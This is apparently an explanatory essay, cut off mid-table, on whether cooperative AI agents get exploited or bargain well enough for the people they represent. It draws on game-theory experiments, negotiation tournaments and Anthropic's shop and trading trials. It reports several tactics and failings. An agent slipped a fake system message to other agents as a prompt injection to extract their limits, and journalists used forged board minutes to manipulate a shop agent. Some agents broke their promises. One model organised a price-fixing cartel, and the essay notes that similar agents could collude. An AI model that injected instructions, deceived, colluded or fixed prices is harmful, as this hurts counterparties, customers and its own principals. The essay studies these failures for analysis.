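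Language models can act on the reasons for cooperating in a repeated game when a prompt states them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received capacity in proportion to it. Agents bid selfishly when told to consider only the current round. Others played ten rounds and were told that everyone would save money by bidding less, and advised to match low bids and punish high ones. In one run, an agent that had earned 0.50 by bidding 0.5 cut its bid to 0.1 and held it there, expecting to earn 0.90 once its rival followed. The agents put less weight on joint profit as the last round approached, and almost none once a rival had stopped cooperating.

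Yao and colleagues describe the low bids as good for social welfare, but they count only the bidders. The seller of the capacity receives 1.0 from two bids of 0.5 and 0.2 from two bids of 0.1. If both bidders value the capacity equally, each gains 0.4 from the lower bids and the seller loses 0.8, so the cooperation serves both principals but adds nothing to total welfare.

The argument from repetition fails when both sides know which round is the last, because selfish players who reason backwards from it never cooperate. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer going bankrupt, whose best customers start claiming that the goods are defective and refuse to pay. He also assumes that players recognise each other and remember what happened. An AI agent that starts every conversation afresh can't do that unless its principal supplies the records, and even good records don't help against a counterparty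 that can return under a new name.

### A disposition that others can see

Being trustworthy can pay even in a one-off deal. In the trust game, an investor who expects the banker to keep everything sends nothing. If the investor knows that the banker will return half, the investor sends the full $100, which becomes $300, and each side ends with $150. Returning half costs the banker $150 at that point, but the banker received the $300 only because the investor expected repayment.

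The economist Robert Frank built a theory of emotion on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Collins's (2012) summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt holds people back from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Frank concluded that calculating, selfish people would chronically do worse than the impulsive and emotional majority.

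The counterparty must be able to tell faithful agents from faithless ones, and the trust game shows roughly how accurately. Suppose half of all bankers return $150 and the other half keep all $300. The investor has a test that classifies bankers correctly with probability a, and sends $100 only to those who pass. Faithful bankers then earn 150a on average and faithless ones earn 300(1 − a), so faithful bankers earn more only if a is above 2/3. The investor needs the same accuracy to profit, because $100 sent to a banker who passes brings back 150a on average. If the test is less accurate, the investor keeps the money and even faithful bankers get no business.

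*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critical review of Frank's theory, traces it to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", a disposition to cooperate with others of the same disposition even when defecting would gain them more. The theory's weak point is explaining why anyone would stick to this policy once the other side has committed itself. Frank's answer is that people cannot easily switch off guilt. The problem matters more for AI agents because a principal can change an agent's instructions in seconds. A counterparty therefore has to be confident both that the agent is honest now and that it will still be honest when its turn comes to keep the agreement.

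In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described the remedy of sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change and letting the other side see them. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai proved in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that when players act through agents whose contracts everyone knows, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the game's only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, as with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

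But a visible commitment can also favour an aggressive agent. Fershtman and Judd had shown this in 1987 for firms whose owners reward managers for sales as well as profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their combined output:

| What the owners do | Output | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
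| One visibly commits an agent to sell 6 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both reward their agents partly for sales | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 and 11.5 |
| Both commit their agents to hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |

The owner who commits to 6 gains because the rival sees the commitment and cuts its own output to 3. If the rival could not see it, the rival would keep selling 4, and the aggressive owner would earn 12 instead of 16. Two owners with cooperative agents each earn as much as the single aggressive owner, but their customers pay the highest price in the table.

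### Similarity as a signal

AI agents might be able to reveal their dispositions in a way that people cannot, because both sides of a deal may be running the same model or closely related ones. An agent that knew its partner reasoned as it did could expect the partner to make the same choice. Suppose both intend to cooperate, and one thinks that if it defected, its partner would defect too with probability s. Defecting would then earn it 1 point with probability s and 5 points otherwise, an expected 5 − 4s. This is no better than the 3 points from cooperating if s is at least 1/2. Similarity can therefore deter defection just as a permanent threat of punishment can, and at the same threshold.

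Philosophers dispute this reasoning. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Causal decision theory excludes this evidence because the agent's choice doesn't affect the partner's, so it recommends defecting even against a perfect copy.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%, with ten trials at each level. Without a similarity score, every model except the two-year-old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of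 trials, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose erratically throughout.

The models seem to have cooperated because they judged it profitable rather than out of goodwill, and a principal might welcome that. Kundu and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for seventeen kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent at every level of similarity, while concern for joint welfare was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners should expect to make the same choice became steadily more common as the similarity score rose.

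However, some models cooperate even when the score carries no information about their partner. In a further experiment with five models, the prompt attributed the score to a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the score as noise, but even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of trials, respectively, when it reached 100%.

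The models were also poor judges of similarity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers agreed so rarely that agents given the agreement rate as their similarity score defected almost every time. When the models instead read one another's answers and explanations and rated the similarity themselves, the ratings were high and the agents cooperated much more. A counterparty could therefore obtain cooperation with an easily faked similarity label. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge a different danger with a genuine signal, which similar agents could use to collude against their users or third parties.

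### Warmth in 180,000 negotiations

Games with two moves leave out the conversation that decides whether most deals succeed. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied this conversation in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, using a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. In a preliminary round, the agents haggled over a used table. In the main round, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair, bringing the total to 180,098 negotiations.

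The price negotiations, over the table and the chair, were distributive, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. The two contract negotiations were integrative. They covered several issues that mattered more to one side than the other, so both could gain by trading concessions across issues. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

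Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly, sympathetic and understanding) and separately for dominance (being assertive and pressing one's own interests). An agent can be high on both. The researchers then estimated how each trait related to what the agent won. Their estimates imply these differences for an agent that scores 50 points higher on one trait:

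| | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (money) | +6 | −6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair (money) | +3 | no clear effect | +3 | +4 |
| Employment (points) | +112 | −33 | no clear effect | +28 |
| Rental (points) | +226 | −90 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they won more overall because they reached more deals. They asked more questions, expressed more thanks and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

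The advantage of warmth depends heavily on how much the principal loses when a negotiation fails. In the rental negotiations, 63% of attempts succeeded, and a deal was worth about 2,700 points on average, against 500 for no deal. A warm agent that gave up 90 points per deal would make up for the loss by raising its success rate from 63% to about 66%. If the principal had another flat worth 2,500 points to fall back on, a deal would add only about 200 points, and even a 100% success rate would not make up for the concession. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also count for less against someone with very poor alternatives, who will keep negotiating even if treated coldly.

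Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies did well, but the two are only loosely alike. Axelrod's term describes a strategy's moves, in that it never defects first, whereas warmth in this tournament was a manner that an agent could combine with any aim. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one of the successful entries, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport above all ("You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist") and then to use what it learned to extract "every drop of value". Matthew Jackson raised the reverse case about ChatGPT, which he thought might be helpful without being pleasant. The tournament is good evidence for courtesy, but much weaker evidence on whether an agent should weigh the other side's payoff.

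The Art of the Deal, an openly ruthless agent instructed to win without regard to fairness, struggled to win much because other agents walked away from it so often. Inject+Voss did better with concealed manipulation. It used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to another AI system into text that the system will read. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system message, asking them to list three offers from their opening bid to their final one and assuring them that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. If a counterpart then proposed anything worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12% of the field.

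The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away terms before every negotiation. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations had similar instructions and hid this reasoning from the other side. Its thorough preparation and secrecy evidently didn't put off its counterparts, who gave it the second-highest ratings in the competition.

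The evidence on warmth is limited. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions. The two traits together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents won across negotiations. Every agent ran on the same small model from 2024, no humans bargained, and no pair could build on an earlier deal. A stronger model or an experienced human buyer might make no concessions in response to warmth.

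### Mediation

A mediator represents neither side, so it cannot concede too much on a principal's behalf. Its task is to find something that both sides will accept. The best-known experiment with AI mediation tested the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

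The 5,734 participants generally preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Members of each group also tended to move closer together in their views during the discussion. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting views while keeping to the majority's position.

This is the most encouraging result for the kind of work Mei proposed, but a cooperative disposition, as the games measure it, explains little of the machine's success, which came from predicting what each person would endorse. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, since they were approving a wording, not dividing an estate or settling a claim. In a dispute over money, each side has reason to misstate what it would accept, and a mediator that relies on what people tell it may favour whoever exaggerates most.

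## Can other parties exploit a cooperative AI?

One way to measure an agent's exploitability is to take the most that a counterparty who knows how the agent behaves could earn against it, and subtract what the counterparty would earn by dealing fairly.

Take ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Two players who cooperate throughout score 30 each. Other pairings come out like this:

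| Agent | Counterparty | Agent scores | Counterparty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 9 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects only in the last round | 27 | 32 |

If an agent always cooperates, a counterparty that always defects gains 20 extra points and the agent loses all 30 of its own. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns the counterparty 14 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. The counterparty does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth; it then gains 2 points and the agent loses 3. Defecting in the last two rounds earns it 30, the same as if it had never defected.

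Over 100 rounds, the gain from exploiting an unconditional cooperator grows to 200 points, while the gain from exploiting tit-for-tat is still 2. That some Claude models readily cooperate in the final round is therefore a minor weakness, because it risks only the 3 points the agent expected from that round. In a real contract, the loss depends on how much is left to the last transaction, which a principal can usually keep small.

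Forgiveness is more dangerous. Suppose an agent always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers defection with cooperation with probability q. A counterparty that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 points when it defects and an average of 3q when it cooperates. Its overall average is (5 + 3q)/2, which exceeds the 3 points it would earn by always cooperating if q is above 1/3. An agent can therefore safely forgive occasional defections, which helps when some are accidents, but forgiving more than a third of them gives its partner a reason to keep defecting. Anthropic's reciprocating models in Affonso's games cooperated after only 4% to 9% of defections.

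Retaliation also requires the agent to know that the other side has cheated. A counterparty can exploit an agent that forgives too much by defecting, but it can also exploit one that believes too much by lying about what it did or what something is worth. It can also appeal to the agent's training to be helpful by asking for favours, which a payoff table leaves out.

### Defecting on a forgiving agent

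*Agentic Large Language Models* describes 100-round games in which two early chatbots, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, seldom retaliated against opponents who defected only occasionally. With the payoffs above, a counterparty who defected ten times without retaliation would gain 20 points, and the agent would lose 30.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested such models among less cooperative players in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most of their tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each player faced all the others, and strategies with above-average scores gained copies in the next phase. In the harshest tournament, each match had only a 25% chance of continuing after every round, too low for even the threat of permanent punishment to deter defection.

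In the shorter matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted and cooperated in 2.2% of its moves. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, up from about 87% against the same strategies in longer matches. Both copies of GPT-4o-mini had been eliminated by the third of the five phases.

That result makes GPT-4o-mini's losses look larger than they were. The two models' average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, but the rule for assigning copies squared each strategy's score relative to the average, and the researchers ran the tournament only once. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the same habit helped GPT-4o-mini grow from two copies to three. Its weakness was that it cooperated whether or not cooperation was the better strategy.

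An agent that retaliates still needs to be able to target whoever exploited it. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested copies of a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, with different private instructions. Neutral agents were told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents not to deceive or take advantage of anyone, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own benefit. All could send messages between rounds. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, but they earned only 1.69 points per round against a neutral partner, while two neutral agents playing each other earned 2.33 each.

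Lying was very effective in a four-player game where players chose each round between harvesting apples from a shared resource and doing the unrewarded cleaning that kept it productive. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points per round when nobody could send messages and 7.13 when everyone could, while each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The others could punish the liar only by letting the resource decline for everyone, whereas a victim in the two-player game could stop cooperating with the liar. A cooperative agent is similarly vulnerable in a joint venture whose partners share the proceeds regardless of who did the work.

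### Lying to a credulous agent

Some of the lies a cooperative AI encounters will come from other AI agents. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in games where they announced their moves before choosing them. When breaking its promise would benefit a model and harm the group, the model broke it 38.4% of the time on average.

Such lies may not succeed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had AI buyers and sellers haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. As soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range containing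 its opponent's. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargained against a copy of themselves, with 80 trials for each arrangement.

GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. The informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

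Yet the uninformed agents got the better deals, taking between 58% and 70% of the surplus (the gap between the two reservation prices). They did not know the other side's limit, and in about two thirds of trials they opened with an offer beyond it, which worked as a tough opening position. The informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, so the seller's misleading messages had evidently not hurt the buyer.

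This is reassuring about current models as liars, but less reassuring about how they would fare against a skilled liar. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. When one trained version sold to an untrained copy, it pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average. The seller's honesty score also fell, but the researchers attribute its gains mainly to aggressive offers. The buyer's failure was therefore more like conceding too much than believing a lie, and ordinary software that blocked any bid above the reservation price would have prevented it.

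Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of credulity. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

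As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener that ignored the scout as soon as contradictions showed it was lying.

Making agents more suspicious would not solve the problem, because a suspicious agent also ignores honest dissent. In a companion experiment, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while each agent's private facts pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a more capable model can be better at rejecting lies without being worse at accepting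 honest dissent.

### Recognising an adversary and acting on it

An agent that identifies a saboteur may still fail to do anything useful about it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents that negotiated 20 projects in a row, each with five issues to settle. A deal needed four votes. One agent secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail, but had to keep its public explanations plausible. After each negotiation, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness, and only those scores carried over to the next.

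By the fifth negotiation of the main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy participant in at least 82.5% of their assessments, but this did not help them much. In a second setting, with one hard bargainer among the four honest agents, agents running Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations without trust scores. With scores but no advice on using them, they reached one in 35.5% to 45%, depending on how they calculated the scores. When the researchers also told them how to use the scores in proposals and votes, the rate rose to between 58% and 68.5%.

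Better scores did not cause the improvement. When agents with advice were given scores formed without it, agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The advice also depended on the scores, since agents given random ones showed no statistically clear gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally good at spotting the saboteur but gained at most 16 points.

The saboteur had only one vote, so it could block a deal only if an honest agent also voted no. Honest agents often did, because they were holding out for better terms, sometimes from a proposer they trusted. Their problem was too little cooperation with trustworthy partners rather than generosity to the saboteur. Not every model needed trust scores to cooperate. In the main setting, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of negotiations without them.

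*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a similar problem in ordinary two-party bargaining. The agents worked out early and accurately what the other side valued, but did not reliably get better deals as a result. When they gave the other side something it wanted, they often didn't ask for anything valuable in return.

### Appealing to helpfulness

In early 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, said that its task was to "generate profits" and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

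Customers persuaded Claudius to give them many discount codes and used them to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

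The shop lost money, only partly because of persuasion. The steepest fall in its net worth came when Claude bought metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost, often without researching the price. Claude also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

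For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

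Seymour Cash, the new boss, probably deserves little of the credit. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better. Even so, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to the job.

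In November 2025, Anthropic put Claudius in charge of a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, again with instructions to make a profit. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, described the results in an article republished by To Vima. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, enforced its rules while only a few colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Over more than 140 messages, one convinced it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule to tell it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

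The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge, and at first it rejected requests for lower prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and the minutes of an imaginary board meeting, which suspended the chief executive's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these to Seymour Cash, which accepted them, and everything was free again.

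By this stage, the testers had moved from appealing to Claudius's generosity to fraud, which a more businesslike agent might not have stopped. Claudius's training to be helpful may still have made it more inclined to accept the forgery than to challenge it. Anthropic and Andon Labs instead suggested that the long message history had made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than the models it sells. The testers were also unusually determined. Some of Anthropic's staff tried to trick the agent for fun, and Anthropic had brought in the journalists to test it.

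Appeals to pity can also work in more ordinary bargaining. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) recounts that agents in an earlier test, NegotiationArena, improved their payoffs by 20% by pretending to be desperate. The paper's proposed freight system offers some protection because a fixed program sets every price and the language model only writes the messages. A sad story can therefore change the wording of a reply but not the price.

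### Better models and repeated tricks

Many cooperative models are harder to exploit than Claudius was, as their quick retaliation in Affonso's games suggests. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) pitted language models against 240 classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models performed about as well as the best strategies. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models adjusted within a few rounds, at least as quickly as people do.

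These experiments show that AI agents can be fooled, but not that they are easier to fool than the people they would replace. People also fall for forged documents and hard-luck stories. The shop and the kiosk had no human manager facing the same customers, and the bargaining and scout experiments had no human players.

Claudius's second phase and the scout experiment both suggest that resistance to exploitation has also improved. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a year-round vending business, some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that GPT-5.1 did poorly because it had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers." It paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 turned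 $500 into just over $8,000 on average, though it organised a price-fixing cartel in a competitive version of the test.

Training a model for the task can help too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models acting as buyers sometimes revealed the most they could pay, which tells a seller how much it can charge. They trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it kept and penalising it for exceeding its budget. The trained model outperformed much larger models and stayed effective against hostile sellers.

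None of this removes a risk that comes from scale. A person who talks one shop assistant into a discount has to start again with the next, who may be less obliging. One AI model may serve thousands of principals, and a trick that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the others. Suppose a trick takes $500 of effort to develop, works one time in five and brings in $5 when it does. An attacker would need about 500 attempts to break even, which is unrealistic with a single clerk but easy with a widely used purchasing agent. Free snacks from one kiosk aren't worth sending 140 messages, but the forged board minutes could go to a thousand kiosks at almost no extra cost.

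Anthropic's multiagent experiments support the premise that copies behave alike. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 independently chose the same name for their code branches. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different instructions and histories. But in the negotiation tournament described earlier, where every agent ran on the same model, Inject+Voss did well by using its fake system message on one opponent after another.

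The developer can also fix every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. But someone has to notice the trick first, and an agent that starts each conversation afresh can't warn the others as a cheated shop assistant would. A company could pool the records of all its agents to catch a repeated trick, but the agents in Sarker and colleagues' experiment needed advice on how to use such information before it helped them much.

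## Does a cooperative AI bargain hard enough for the person it represents?

An agent can cost its principal money even when the other side is honest. An agent buying for someone, for example, has little reason to push for a lower price if it values the seller's gain almost as much as the buyer's.

### Haggling over a single price

Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle for someone who would pay up to $80, from a seller who would accept $40. Any price in between leaves both people better off than no sale. Bargaining over the price is distributive, because the two gains always add up to $40.

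Mei and colleagues' payoff weights show how much such an agent would care about the price. At a price of p, the buyer gains 80 − p and the seller gains p − 40. An agent that puts a weight of b on the buyer's gain therefore scores the sale at

b × (80 − p) + (1 − b) × (p − 40).

Each extra dollar on the price changes this score by 1 − 2b points. A selfish agent, with b = 1, loses one point per dollar. An agent with b = 0.6, the figure for people, loses a fifth of a point. An agent with b = 0.5, the figure for both chatbots, scores every price from $40 to $80 the same.

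Mei and colleagues also used a formula that replaces each payoff with its square root. An extra dollar then counts for more when it goes to the side that has gained less, so the agent favors more equal splits. With equal weights, this agent aims for $60, where each side gains $20. With a weight of 0.6 on the buyer, it aims for about $52.

| Price | b = 1 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.5, with square roots |
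|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 3.2 |
| $50 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 4.3 |
| $60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4.5 |
| $70 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 4.3 |
| $80 | 0 | 16 | 20 | 3.2 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores determine how much risk an agent will take for a better price. Suppose the seller asks for $70, and the agent can either accept or insist on $60 and risk losing the sale. The selfish agent scores 10 by accepting and 20 if the seller gives in, so it insists whenever it thinks the seller is more likely than not to give in. The agent with a weight of 0.6 scores 18 by accepting and 20 if the seller gives in, so it insists only if it is more than 90% sure. The inequality-averse agent prefers $60 but needs to be about 97% sure before it insists. The agent that simply weighs both sides equally never insists.

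An agent with these weights could also exceed its principal's limit. Each dollar paid above $80 is a loss to the buyer and an equal gain to the seller, so an agent with a b of 0.5 would pay any price rather than lose the deal, and one with a b of 0.6 would pay up to $160. A cap on bids would again prevent this, but a cap of $80 would not help bring the price down towards $40.

The inequality-averse agent would rather pay $60, the equal split, than $50, even if the seller were happy with $50. An equal split is a respectable result, which makes this agent seem the safest of the cooperative ones, but to work out that split it has to know that the seller would accept $40. If it doesn't, it may settle halfway between the two opening offers, which favours whichever side made the more extreme offer.

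### Trading one issue for another

The same weights do much better in integrative bargaining. Suppose delivery of the bicycle would be worth $30 to the buyer and cost the seller $10, and payment in cash the same day would be worth $15 to the seller and cost the buyer $5. Doing both adds $30 to the total gain.

A buyer's agent with a b of 0.6 favours both delivery and paying in cash. Delivery adds 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14 points to its score, and cash adds 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. With both in the deal, the buyer gains $25 even at a price of $80, compared with $20 from a $60 sale with neither. An agent that haggles poorly can therefore still do well for its principal if it finds enough of these trades.

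A selfish agent could find them too, but it would pay cash only in return for something worth at least $5 to the buyer, such as a discount. That might take longer to arrange, and the sale might fall through, but if it worked, the buyer would be better off. The cooperative agent offers to pay cash without asking for anything in return, because the benefit to the seller is reason enough.

### Trading people's belongings

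Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone.

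In the market whose deals the employees carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time, without exchanging the goods. One again used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

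The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Losing $2.45 on a box of ping-pong balls is minor for most people, but a principal who can't recognise a bad deal has no reason to replace the agent that made it.

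Telling an agent to be tough made little difference in Anthropic's experiment with 69 people. Some employees asked for hard bargaining, while one wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that reflected the asking prices they had given in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices after adjusting for asking prices, or on the chance of a sale or what buyers paid. An experiment this small could have missed a modest effect, and the people who asked for toughness may have differed from the rest in other ways.

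Opus 4.5 got better prices than Haiku as both a buyer and a seller, even though it was much more cooperative than Haiku in Affonso's games. This suggests that a cooperative model need not be a weak bargainer. But it doesn't show that Opus bargained hard enough, because no person haggled against it. If all the agents in a market are equally soft, the effects on price cancel out and prices look normal.

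#### Books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could check how well the agents understood their tastes. The agents' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing.

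Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted. Bargaining harder would not have fixed this, because an agent that ranked the books wrongly would have pushed for the wrong one. When the researchers repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did, as in the first experiment.

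According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their principal's list so that every agent could get one.

The principals may have wanted those concessions, even though they look like kindness that left the principals worse off, since the aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. If the agents were told to cooperate, they were also only following instructions.

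### Negotiating against people

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fought over twelve territories, and only one could win. Each had a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players could negotiate in private and send troops to help one another, but their agreements weren't binding.

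Forty students and staff from the University of California, Berkeley played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with an AI agent in the person's place. The middle column below averages over agents running on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players:

| | People | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
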